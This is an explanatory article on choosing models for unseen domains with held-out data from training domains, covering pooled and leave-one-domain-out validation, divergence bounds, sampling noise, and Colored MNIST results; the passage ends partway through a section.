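# Training-domain validation sets: choosing a model for an unseen domain with held-out data from known domains

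## How a training-domain validation set is built and used

A training-domain validation set is a set of labelled examples from the same sources as a model's training data, kept out of training. Developers score every candidate model on it and keep the one with the highest score. This practice is routine when the model will handle more data from those sources. It is harder to justify when the model will work somewhere nobody has sampled, such as a hospital that contributed no scans or a wildlife camera at a new site.

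Ecologists identify animals by running image classifiers on photographs from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras left at fixed locations. Each location has its own background, lighting and mix of species, so it is a *domain*, meaning a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations. It misclassified 19% of images from the familiar locations and 41% from the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar in the two groups.

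*Domain generalization* is the problem of training a model on several domains so that it predicts well on a domain from which no data are available. The domains that supply labelled data are the training domains, and the unseen one is the test domain. Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, in which the developer has unlabelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a developer with no data from the test domain has to assume that some statistical regularity in the training domains also holds there.

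The simplest way to train is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which finds the model f with the lowest average error over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on one example. ERM doesn't use information about which domain an example came from. The developer must still choose the learning rate, batch size, regularization strength, architecture, and which checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) to keep. This is called *model selection*. Different choices produce different models, and two models that do equally well at familiar camera sites may do quite differently at a new one.

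### The procedure

Suppose we have four domains, A, B, C and D, and treat D as the unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose DomainBed software compares training methods and selection rules on image benchmarks, proceed as follows.

1. Shuffle the examples in each of A, B and C and split them, 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Draw a number of hyperparameter settings at random (20 in DomainBed) and train one candidate per setting on the three larger parts together.
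3. Combine the three smaller parts into one validation set and measure every candidate's accuracy on it.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest accuracy, and only then test it on D.

From here on, *pooled validation* refers to this rule. The name comes from the paper's earlier version, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) "pool the validation subsets" of the training domains.

The last step varies. DomainBed tests the chosen model as it stands. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, instead uses the winning hyperparameters to train a new model on all the data from the training domains, including the validation part. This recovers a fifth of the data, but only the hyperparameters have been validated, not the final model itself.

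The shuffle in step 1 also needs care because camera traps often fire bursts of frames a second apart. A random split can put one frame in training and a nearly identical one in validation, so a model can score well by memorizing. To avoid this, Beery and colleagues did not let training and validation share an image sequence. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, went further with a classifier for 33 groups of African animals and kept all the images from any one site in a single partition. What the score measures then depends on how the developer defines a domain. If each camera site is a domain, this is no longer pooled validation, because every validation image comes from a camera absent from training, but it may still be if a domain is a country or a monitoring project.

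### Leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection

*Leave-one-domain-out validation* (LODO) holds out whole domains. For each hyperparameter setting, the developer trains one model without A, one without B and one without C, scores each on the domain it wasn't trained on, and averages the three accuracies. The developer then trains a final model on all three domains with the best setting. This assumes that the training domains and the test domain are drawn from one wider distribution over domains, so that accuracy on a left-out domain is evidence about accuracy on the test domain. LODO is closer to the real task than pooled validation, but it needs three training runs per setting instead of one. Zaveri notes that each of those runs also uses one domain fewer than the final model will, so LODO may favour settings that suit a smaller and narrower training set.

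*Oracle selection* chooses a model using labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark a method, because the problem assumes that this data is unavailable. It can still show how much better selection could be, though imperfectly. Their version considers only the last checkpoint of each run, to limit how often it uses the test domain, so it can miss a better model saved earlier.

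Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that pooled validation "assumes that the training and test examples follow similar distributions", and in support they cite a bound on test error that depends on the divergence between domains. This assumption is awkward in a field that exists because test domains differ from training domains, and no one can check it beforehand without data from the test domain. How similar the distributions have to be depends on what the developer will use the score for.

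### Estimating accuracy and ordering the candidates

To select a model, a developer needs the pooled score only to rank the candidates correctly, not to predict how accurate each will be in the test domain. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, make the same point about ordinary tuning, where the domain does not change: validation error serves mainly to rank configurations, and its absolute value does not matter.

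The invented figures below show how much pooled accuracy can differ from accuracy at a new camera site. The three candidates' pooled accuracies stay the same throughout, and the last two columns give their accuracy at two new sites.

| Candidate | Pooled validation | New site 1 | New site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96% | 72% | 90% |
| Q | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| R | 94% | 67% | 93% |

The pooled score is at least 24 points too high for every candidate at site 1, but it still picks the best model. At site 2 it is off by at most 6 points and is exactly right for Q, but it picks P, the worst of the three.

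Two measures describe how well validation data orders the candidates. The first, *rank transfer*, is how closely the candidates' order on validation data matches their order in the test domain. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measure it as the Spearman correlation between validation loss and deployment loss over a fixed set of candidates. Spearman's coefficient compares ranks and ignores the size of the gaps. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and n is the number of candidates. It is 1 when the orders agree and −1 when one reverses the other. In the table, it is 1 for site 1 and −0.5 for site 2. Nagarsekar and colleagues stress that deployment can be much harder than validation without changing the candidates' order, but that if a shift changes which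 model is best, selection fails however precisely one measures the validation score.

*Selection regret* is the test-domain accuracy of the best candidate in the pool minus that of the selected candidate. It is zero at site 1 and 5 points at site 2. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) call this quantity the "selection gap" in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, which covers medical imaging when unlabelled images from the new domain are available. Regret only compares the selected model with others in the pool, so if all 20 candidates are poor, it can be zero even though the selected model is useless.

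The two measures can disagree because rank transfer depends on every candidate, while regret depends only on the one selected. If the pooled score puts the true fifth-best of 20 candidates first, moves the true top four down one place each, and ranks the rest correctly, the Spearman correlation is still 0.985. Whether the mistake matters depends on how far the fifth-best model trails the best, which the correlation does not measure. Zaveri warns that a high correlation over all candidates does not guarantee a good choice near the top. Most of a high coefficient can come from separating very poor settings from decent ones, which is usually easy.

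The distinction affects how to interpret a fall in accuracy. Fergus released the checkpoint with the highest validation score, a macro-F1 (an average over species that balances missed animals against false identifications) of 0.995. The system then named the species correctly in 90.1% of 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, countries that had contributed no training data. The metrics differ, so the gap is only indicative, but the validation score was plainly a poor guide to performance in the new countries. Fergus may still have chosen the right checkpoint, but checking this would require the rejected checkpoints' results on the same images.

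### A worked example: the PACS pool

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a benchmark of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons, 1,670 photographs and 3,929 sketches. If photographs are the test domain, the three training domains hold 8,321 images. A 20% split sets aside about 1,664 of these for validation, made up of roughly 410 paintings, 469 cartoons and 786 sketches.

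Sketches make up 47% of that pool, only because the benchmark contains more of them. A one-point gain on sketches therefore raises the pooled score nearly twice as much as a one-point gain on paintings, which can change which candidate is selected. Suppose one candidate scores 90% on paintings, 92% on cartoons and 97% on sketches, and another scores 94%, 94% and 93%. The first has the higher pooled score, 93.9% to 93.5%. If each domain counts equally, the second scores higher, 93.7% to 93.0%. Li and colleagues describe photographs as the least abstract of the four styles and sketches as the most abstract, so the domain with the most weight is arguably the one least like the test domain, photographs.

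The remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each domain and average the results. Published descriptions do not always make clear which version a study used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe accuracy on the "union of validation subsets", which would let large domains dominate, but Facebook's *model_selection.py*, the DomainBed file that carries out the selection, takes the plain mean of the per-domain accuracies. Balanced accuracy does not solve the problem either because, as Zaveri observes, it weights classes equally but not domains. Weighting domains equally does not guarantee a better choice of model, since the test domain may resemble some of the three training domains more than others, but it does keep the choice from being decided by how much data happened to be collected from each domain.

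### Sampling noise in the pooled score

A pool of 1,664 images is also a sample, so another random split would give slightly different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items, √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% accuracy on 1,664 images, the standard error is about 0.53 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way. If accuracy is 95% in each domain, weighting the domains equally raises the standard error only to 0.56 points.

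The noise that matters for selection is in the difference between two candidates' scores. If each were scored on its own sample of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.76 points. But both are scored on the same images and tend to misclassify the same hard ones, so part of the noise cancels. If two candidates each misclassify 83 images and share 50 of those mistakes, exactly one of them is correct on 66 images, and the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar relation across many tests of language models, where the paired error of a difference is typically about as large as the error of one model's score. In the example, a lead of less than about one point, or 16 images, is still compatible with chance, and the best few of 20 candidates can easily be closer together than that.

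These figures assume that the images are independent. When items come in related groups, the true error is larger. Miller found it was as much as three times the naive value on a reading test with many questions per passage. Bursts of frames from one camera cause the same problem, and Fergus computed confidence intervals for the African test images by resampling whole camera sites. These errors also don't account for the change of domain. On PACS, the half-point error describes how much the score would vary over new paintings, cartoons and sketches. A pool ten times as large would reduce it to less than 0.2 points, but would not show how the model performs on photographs, because it would contain none.

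The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, even as an estimate of accuracy on the training domains, and the winning candidate may owe its place to luck. If 20 candidates all had a true accuracy of 95% and their errors were independent, the highest measured score would on average be about 96%. Schneider and colleagues examined published records of hyperparameter searches that involved no new domain, counting only searches in which tuning had achieved some measurable improvement on test data. In about 60% of these, the search never replaced a better configuration with a worse one that had a higher validation score. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on test data than the default or the first configuration tried.

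## What the divergence bound proves about choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz support pooled validation by citing a bound from *A theory of learning from different domains*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010). The bound limits how much higher a model's error can be in the test domain than in the training domains. Ben-David and colleagues proved it for domain adaptation rather than domain generalization, and for models with two possible labels. It bounds one model's error at a time, so applying it to a choice between several models takes further reasoning.

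We start with a single training domain. S(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a random input from the training domain, and T(h) is the same probability for the test domain. S(h, h′) and T(h, h′) are the probabilities that models h and h′ disagree on a random input from the training and test domains, respectively. H is the set of models under consideration, such as every setting of one network's weights.

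### Measuring the distance between domains

Ben-David and colleagues begin with a simple version, their Theorem 1:

T(h) ≤ S(h) + d₁ + (how often the two domains label the same input differently)

Here d₁ is the L1 distance, which is twice the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical input distributions and 2 for domains with no inputs in common.

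No finite sample is enough to estimate this distance accurately for arbitrary distributions. Two samples of photographs almost never share an exact image, even if one camera took them all, so some set of images almost always separates the samples perfectly. The distance also counts differences that no model in the class could respond to. In an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), training inputs lie on a line at odd multiples of a small step, and test inputs lie at even multiples. The domains share no inputs, so d₁ is 2 and the bound is useless, since no error rate exceeds 1. Yet if the models in the class are all thresholds, which give one label below a cut-off and the other above it, none of them can distinguish the two domains well.

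The *H-divergence* removes both faults by considering only the sets of inputs to which some model in H gives the label 1. The bound uses a variant, the *HΔH-divergence*, which considers only the sets of inputs on which two models in H disagree:

d = 2 × the largest value of |S(h, h′) − T(h, h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H

Two thresholds disagree only on points between their cut-offs. If each domain in the example has 100 evenly weighted points, any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. The rate of disagreement therefore differs between the domains by at most 0.01, and d, which is twice the largest such difference, is 0.02.

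A developer can estimate such a divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. This needs inputs from both domains but no labels. If the two samples are the same size and H contains the reverse of each of its models, the H-divergence between the samples is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the share of inputs that the best separating classifier in H misclassifies. A classifier that does no better than chance gives 0, a perfect one gives 2, and one that is wrong 42.5% of the time gives 0.30. For the HΔH-divergence, the separating classifier must output 1 exactly where two models in H disagree.

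With m inputs per sample, the true H-divergence exceeds the estimate by at most 4√((v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable even for linear models, so Ben-David and colleagues use an approximate one, which underestimates the divergence. The theorem requires an upper limit on the divergence.

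### The bound and its proof

The divergence depends only on inputs, and labels enter the bound through the *joint error* λ. Let h* be the model in H with the lowest total error across the two domains. Then λ = S(h*) + T(h*), which is small only if one model in H does well in both domains.

In the threshold example, the training points all have label 0 and the test points all have label 1. No input occurs in both domains, so no input has two labels, but any threshold that does well in one domain does badly in the other. With 100 points in each domain, λ is 0.99. Although the divergence is tiny, models that make no mistakes in the training domain misclassify at least 99% of the test points.

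Leaving out sampling error, Theorem 2 is

T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + λ

The proof uses the triangle inequality for classification error, which holds because two labelling rules can disagree only where at least one of them disagrees with a third.

1. In the test domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so T(h) ≤ T(h*) + T(h, h*).
2. The disagreement in the test domain is at most the disagreement in the training domain plus the change between them, so T(h, h*) ≤ S(h, h*) + |T(h, h*) − S(h, h*)|.
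3. Both models belong to H, so by the definition of d that change is at most ½d.
4. In the training domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so S(h, h*) ≤ S(h) + S(h*).
5. Adding these up gives T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + S(h*) + T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

The published theorem replaces d with an estimate of d from samples and adds a term for the sampling error. The five steps use only rates of disagreement, so they also work for more than two labels, as in PACS.

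Swapping the two domains in the proof gives S(h) ≤ T(h) + ½d + λ. A model's errors in the two domains therefore differ by at most B = ½d + λ. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves the same two-sided bound for any measure of error that obeys the triangle inequality.

### Several training domains

With several training domains, Ben-David and colleagues give each domain j a weight αⱼ, with the weights summing to 1, and treat the weighted mixture as a single domain. In the resulting bound, their Theorem 5, S(h) becomes the weighted average error, d becomes the distance from the test domain to the mixture, and λ becomes the lowest total of weighted average error and test error that any single model can achieve. A mixture can be closer to the test domain than any of its parts, for example if half the patients at a new hospital resemble those at hospital A and half resemble those at hospital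 B. Their Theorem 4 adds up the separate distances to each training domain, so it doesn't account for this benefit of mixing, but it also doesn't require one model that suits all the training domains at once.

Pooling sets each domain's weight to its share of the data, βⱼ. For a single model and m validation examples, Ben-David and colleagues show that the probability of the measured error being off by t or more is at most

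2 exp(−2mt² / Σ(αⱼ²/βⱼ))

The sum equals 1 when the weights match the shares, as they do under pooling, and is larger otherwise, so pooling makes the estimate converge fastest. Pooling gives every image equal influence, whereas any other weighting gives images from some domains more influence than images from others.

The gain in convergence speed can be small. When photographs are the test domain in PACS, weighting the three training styles equally raises the sum to 1.08, so the 1,664 validation images are equivalent to about 1,540. The weights also change the mixture and therefore its distance to the test domain, which more data doesn't reduce. Fast convergence is therefore a weak reason to let sketches make up 47% of the score.

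### What follows for selection

B is the same for every candidate in the class, so the upper limit on test error, S(h) + B, is lowest for the candidate with the lowest training-domain error, which is the one pooled validation tries to find. This is a rather weak justification for pooled validation, because adding the same constant to every score gives no information about how the candidates rank in the test domain.

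The two-sided version does limit the selection regret. Let a be the candidate with the lowest error in the training domains and b the best candidate in the test domain. Then

T(a) ≤ S(a) + B ≤ S(b) + B ≤ T(b) + 2B

so the regret is at most 2B. If every measured validation error is within r of its true value, the limit becomes 2B + 2r. Theorem 5 has the same form: apart from sampling error, its extra terms are d + 2λ, which is 2B.

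*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a value for r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation errors of all N candidates are within r = √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)) of their true values, where n is the number of pooled validation images. With 20 candidates, 1,664 images and δ = 0.05, r is 4.5 percentage points, so sampling adds 9 points to the limit on regret. This r is much larger than the half-point standard error calculated earlier because it covers all the candidates at once and assumes nothing about how accurate they are. The bound does not hold if validation scores were used to produce the candidates, as when a search picks new hyperparameters based on earlier scores.

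By the same reasoning, if S(b) − S(a) is more than 2B, model a must also be better than model b in the test domain, because T(a) ≤ S(a) + B < S(b) − B ≤ T(b). If the gap is smaller, the bound doesn't determine which model is better there.

Suppose model a has a training-domain error of 0.05 and model b has 0.08, half the divergence is 0.15, and λ is 0.04. Then B is 0.19, and the upper limits on test error are 0.24 for a and 0.27 for b. True test errors of 0.20 for a and 0.10 for b satisfy the bound, so choosing a could result in a test error 10 points higher than choosing b.

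These figures are also consistent with the divergence. If h* is wrong on 2% of inputs in each domain, a disagrees with it on at most 7% of training-domain inputs and at least 18% of test-domain inputs. The two rates differ by at least 11 points, and a divergence of this size allows a difference of up to 15. The bound guarantees that a has the lower test-domain error only if b's training-domain error is more than 0.38 above a's. That would put b's training-domain error above 0.43, which is high enough to reject b without the bound.

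In practice, the leading candidates' validation accuracies are often within a point of each other. Liu and colleagues measured how well validation accuracy predicted the test-domain ranking of checkpoints that were within half a point of the best validation accuracy in the same training run. The average Spearman correlation was −0.05 on OfficeHome (pictures of everyday objects in four styles), 0.14 on PACS, and 0.07 on TerraIncognita, a benchmark built from the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues. Sampling noise would produce low correlations over such a narrow range even without a change of domain, so these results are only weak evidence about the effect of the shift. They do show that validation accuracy is little help in choosing between models with such similar scores, which is usually the choice to be made.

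B is also a poor guide to whether validation will choose well. Suppose the three invented candidates from the camera-site table are the whole class. At site 1, P has the lowest total error, 0.04 + 0.28, so λ is 0.32 and B is at least 0.32. At site 2, Q has the lowest total error, so λ is 0.10. Half the divergence there cannot exceed 0.15, because the candidates are rarely wrong and so rarely disagree with each other, which means B is at most 0.25. B is therefore larger at site 1, where validation picks the best candidate, than at site 2, where it picks the worst.

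This happens because B counts any increase in error, even one that all candidates share and that does not change their order. Liu and colleagues write each candidate's test accuracy as an increasing function of its training-domain accuracy, plus a remainder specific to that candidate. Two candidates keep their order in the test domain if the gap between their function values exceeds the largest difference between any two remainders. But the remainders depend on test-domain accuracy, so a developer cannot use this condition to check a choice in advance.

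Real models often keep their accuracy ranking across domains much better than a margin of 2B would suggest. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) attribute this to models agreeing more often than their accuracies imply.

### What a developer cannot check

Estimating the divergence requires unlabelled inputs from the test domain, which are unavailable in domain generalization. Estimating λ also requires labels from that domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled test data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from another domain.

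They illustrate the theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear models that classify a review as positive or negative from counts of common words and word pairs. Clothing reviews were the test domain. They treated λ as negligible, since a single classifier that uses the positive and negative words for every kind of product should do well on all of them. But they remark that for two of the training domains, books and DVDs, the distance alone was "well above 1/2", so the bound allowed a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

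Another of their illustrations sets the quantity corresponding to B to 0.715, a value chosen to resemble this data. Then 2B is 1.43, but two error rates can differ by at most 1, so no validation result could prove which of two models is better on the unseen domain.

Models trained on kinds of product with a greater estimated distance from clothing had higher error on clothing. This is evidence that the distance can rank training domains, which is a different task from ranking candidate models trained on the same domains.

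The bound is probably even looser for neural networks. If a class contains two networks that agree on every painting, cartoon and sketch but disagree on every photograph, half the divergence is 1. Large image networks are flexible enough to bring it close to that value.

A better theorem could not simply drop these terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues consider any learning method that has labelled training-domain data and unlabelled test-domain inputs. They prove that neither a small divergence nor a small λ guarantees anything on its own, even if the training and test domains never label the same input differently. Their proof uses two possible test domains with the same inputs and opposite labels. In the threshold example, the test points could all have label 1 or all have label 0, and the developer's data would be the same either way. Whatever model the method produces, its error rates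 in the two cases add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

Liu and colleagues give a version for model selection. Suppose two candidates predict different labels for some input x. One test domain could consist only of x labeled with the first candidate's prediction, and another only of x labeled with the second's. A rule that uses only training-domain data behaves identically in both cases, so it can't be guaranteed to choose a best candidate in each. This applies to pooled validation, LODO and any other rule that uses only that data. Domains this contrived don't occur in practice, and Liu and colleagues note that validation can still be useful when the shift has some structure. But any guarantee has to come from an assumption about the test domain.

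### When the shift term differs between candidates

B is constant only within one class. A developer comparing architectures could combine them into one large class with a single B. The combined class's divergence would be at least as large as any single architecture's, and its λ would be no larger, so B could go up or down. If each architecture keeps its own B, the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest bound. For example, a small network with a validation error of 0.08 and a B of 0.10 has a bound of 0.18, while a large network with a validation error of 0.05 and a B of 0.19 has a bound of 0.24.

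Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, study this problem for a series of model classes, each containing the one before. Part of their measure of distance between domains is a *transfer exponent* ρ, which describes how much a small excess error in the training domain can grow in the test domain. If a model's training-domain error is 0.01 above the lowest in its class, its test error can exceed that of the training-domain optimum by about 0.01 when ρ = 1, 0.1 when ρ = 2, and 0.32 when ρ = 4 (taking the constant in the definition as 1). They construct cases with simple two-layer networks in which widening the network worsens the exponent but improves the other part of the distance, so neither the smaller nor the larger class reliably transfers better.

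Hanneke and colleagues prove that no method working from samples alone can always match one that knows which model class transfers best. The gap can be arbitrarily large, and a limited amount of labelled test data doesn't remove it. They also give a method whose guarantee matches that of the smallest class containing the best training-domain model, and show that no method can guarantee more without further assumptions. This partly supports choosing by training-domain performance when nothing is known about the shift. But the guarantee covers a procedure that compares sets of near-optimal models across classes, and they do not extend it to picking the model with the lowest validation error.

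Another kind of bound treats domains as random draws from a population of domains. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) shows that expected error on a new domain is at most the average training error plus sampling terms and two penalties for the complexity of the model class, which is roughly how well the class can fit random labels. One penalty shrinks as the total number of examples grows, but the other shrinks only as the number of domains grows. The best model for a new domain should therefore be simpler than the best model for new data from the known domains. The paper describes tuning on held-out examples from known domains as optimistically biased and recommends holding out whole domains.

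The value of this bound is not useful when there are only a handful of training domains. One of its sampling terms is 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of training domains. With δ = 0.05, this term is 2.35 for three domains, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,660 domains. It is reasonable to test whether simpler models do better, but the bound does not establish that they do on a benchmark like PACS.

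### Adding domain discrepancy to the validation score

In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) propose measuring the shift separately for each candidate and including it in the score. They split a network into a representation, which turns an input into features, and a classifier that works on those features. They measure the shift as a distance between the domains' joint distributions of features and labels. Because the features depend on the representation, two candidates with the same validation error can have different shifts.

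For a fixed classifier, their theorem concerns the smallest discrepancy between the known and unseen domains that any representation can achieve while keeping the classification risk (average loss) on the known domains at or below Δ. They prove that this minimum never increases as Δ increases and is a convex function of Δ. From this they conclude that minimising risk conflicts with minimising discrepancy, and that a validation score should cover both.

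The conclusion is stronger than the proof, which shows that a trade-off between risk and discrepancy is possible but not that a given problem has one. That is an empirical matter. Relaxing the limit on risk only adds representations to choose from, so the minimum discrepancy cannot rise, as with any constrained minimum. The theorem also holds if the minimum stays flat, for example when the known and unseen domains are identical and every representation has zero discrepancy. The proof of convexity also assumes that a mixture of two representations is itself an available representation. This holds if the representation can be random, but not in general for an ordinary network that always maps an input to the same features.

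The proposed score is 0.8 times the validation loss plus 0.2 times the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the average features of two domains are after a kernel transformation. Lyu and colleagues set the weight of 0.2 by hand and report similar performance for weights between 0.1 and 0.3. The theorem concerns the discrepancy with the unseen domain, which nobody can measure during validation, so the score uses the discrepancy among the known domains instead. For each hyperparameter setting, they keep only the checkpoints between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss, which discards those with the lowest loss.

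They compared this with pooled validation in DomainBed, using 12 domain generalization algorithms and 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. The datasets were PACS, VLCS (four collections of photographs) and the hardest test domain of Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colours are a misleading clue to the label. The last three columns below are in percentage points and were calculated from their published accuracies.

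| Dataset | Algorithms improved | Mean change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | −0.4 | +2.0 | −4.4 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | +0.5 | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | +1.3 | +5.4 | −0.5 |

On PACS, the new score improved most of the algorithms but lowered average accuracy, so counting wins overstates its benefit. If each win were decided by a fair coin toss, there would be at least seven wins among the 12 algorithms 39% of the time. On Colored MNIST, average accuracy rose from 10.2% to 11.4%, and the best result was 15.6%, so the selected models were still wrong on most of the images. Lyu and colleagues report no error bars, and plain ERM is not among the 12 algorithms. Their comparison tests the discrepancy term and the removal of the lowest-loss checkpoints together, so we can't tell which was responsible for the gains. A shift term that varies between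 candidates addresses a real weakness of the original bound, but these results give little reason to adopt this score.

### Newer bounds

Much of the recent theory is about bounding one model's error more tightly. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on a loose joint-error term, and proposes a bound that covers changes in both inputs and labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also bounds test error by training-domain error plus a measure of shift, and allows the same input to have different labels by chance. A tighter bound narrows the range of possible test errors, but ranking candidates by it can favour one with a worse validation score only if the bound's shift term differs between candidates.

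*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) restates a 2023 bound by Rosenfeld and Garg that includes a term calculated separately for each candidate model. For each candidate, the developer trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the candidate on training-domain inputs and disagree with it on test-domain inputs. The better the critic does both, the higher the upper bound on the candidate's test-domain error. The method needs unlabelled test-domain data. It also assumes that, from the training domain to the test domain, the candidate's error rate rises by no more than its rate of disagreement with the critic. Checking this assumption would require test-domain labels.

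*ODD* (2025) refines this approach by accounting for how much the domains overlap. In its experiments, the refined and original methods each predicted correct lower limits on test accuracy in 89 of 94 cases. Both methods therefore predicted worst-case accuracy well, but correct lower limits do not establish which model is more accurate. If one model is at least 60% accurate and another at least 65%, the first may still be better.

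Two papers directly address how models rank against each other. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) scores a network by comparing the internal circuits it uses in different domains. Its theorem states that ranking networks by this score recovers their true order on unfamiliar domains as the number of sampled domains grows. However, the proof assumes most of what a developer would want to know, because it takes for granted that the score, measured without sampling error, rises with accuracy on those domains. *STAMP* (2026) proves "approximate rank consistency" for a score that needs no test-domain data, but it describes the full ordering of models as empirical, and its guarantee no longer holds if the relation between inputs and labels changes.

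Labelled test data allows a stronger guarantee. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies linear models trained on different sets of variables in the source data, and states its guarantee in terms of the differences between their test-domain errors. Its procedure uses labelled test data to reject candidates that are clearly worse than the best. The remaining selection error depends on the largest difference that the data cannot rule out, and goes to zero as the source and labelled test samples grow.

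## Constructed datasets in which validation picks the wrong model

When a selected model does badly at a new hospital or camera site, it is hard to tell why. The rejected candidates may have been just as bad, or the labels may be too noisy for any model to do well. Constructed datasets remove this uncertainty. The experimenter adds a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training domains but has no relationship, or the reverse relationship, to the label in the test domain. They therefore know beforehand which models should fail and how accurate the best model could be.

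### Colored MNIST

The standard example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, and then a random 25% of the labels are switched. Each label has its own colour, and each digit is printed in one of the two colours. The colour matches the label for 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

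The table shows the accuracy of two idealised candidate models with each domain in turn as the test domain, assuming that the two training domains are the same size. The shape model recognises every digit, so it is wrong only where the label was switched and is right 75% of the time in every domain. The colour model predicts from colour alone.

| Test domain | Colour model, pool | Shape model, pool | Colour model, test | Shape model, test |
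|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| 90% | 45% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 75% |

When the 10% domain is the test domain, the colour model scores 10 points higher than the shape model in pooled validation but 65 points lower on the test domain. Better candidates would not prevent the wrong choice. When shape and colour point to different labels in the pool, colour is right about 65% of the time, so no combination of the two beats colour alone there. A larger validation set would make selecting the colour model more likely.

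When either of the other domains is the test domain, colour is correlated with the label in opposite directions in the two training domains, and pooled validation picks the shape model. The colour model would have scored 15 points higher on the 90% domain and 5 points higher on the 80% domain, but shape is still the right choice for a developer who wants a model that works whichever direction the correlation takes.

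### Results for real networks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average accuracy of 51.5% for ERM with pooled validation on this dataset. Their appendix lists accuracies of 71.7% on the 90% domain, 72.9% on the 80% domain and 10.0% on the 10% domain, close to the 75%, 75% and 10% that the idealised models predict. ERM therefore nearly solved two tasks and failed the third completely, although its average looks like guessing between two labels.

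All 14 algorithms tested scored between 9.8% and 10.5% on the 10% domain with pooled validation. An algorithm called ARM had the highest average, 56.2%, but its advantage comes mostly from scoring 82.0% on the 90% domain, and it scored only 10.2% on the 10% domain.

Oracle selection used the same 20 random hyperparameter settings, so it shows how much of the failure was due to selection. The table gives accuracy on the 10% domain for ERM and the four algorithms that did best under oracle selection. IRM looks for features that make the same final classifier best in every training domain, and VREx penalises differences in error between training domains. MMD makes the domains' features more alike, and Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

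| Algorithm | Pooled validation | Oracle selection | Difference | Oracle's shortfall from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 28.7% | 18.7 | 46.3 |
| Group DRO | 10.0% | 36.8% | 26.8 | 38.2 |
| MMD | 9.9% | 50.6% | 40.7 | 24.4 |
| VREx | 10.2% | 55.2% | 45.0 | 19.8 |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% | 48.3 | 16.5 |

ERM's poor result comes mainly from training, since even the model chosen by the oracle was wrong on over 70% of the test images. For IRM and VREx, the main problem is selection. Their searches produced models that were right more than half the time, but selection by pooled validation chose models that were right a tenth of the time. IRM would therefore appear no better than ERM here in a comparison based on pooled validation. But a model that ignored the image would score about 50%, so IRM's 58.5% is better evidence that it avoided using colour than that it learned shape.

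### Why leave-one-domain-out validation does worse

ERM's average accuracy falls to 36.7% with LODO, because LODO has only two training domains. The accuracies are 50.0% on the 90% domain, 50.1% on the 80% domain and 10.0% on the 10% domain.

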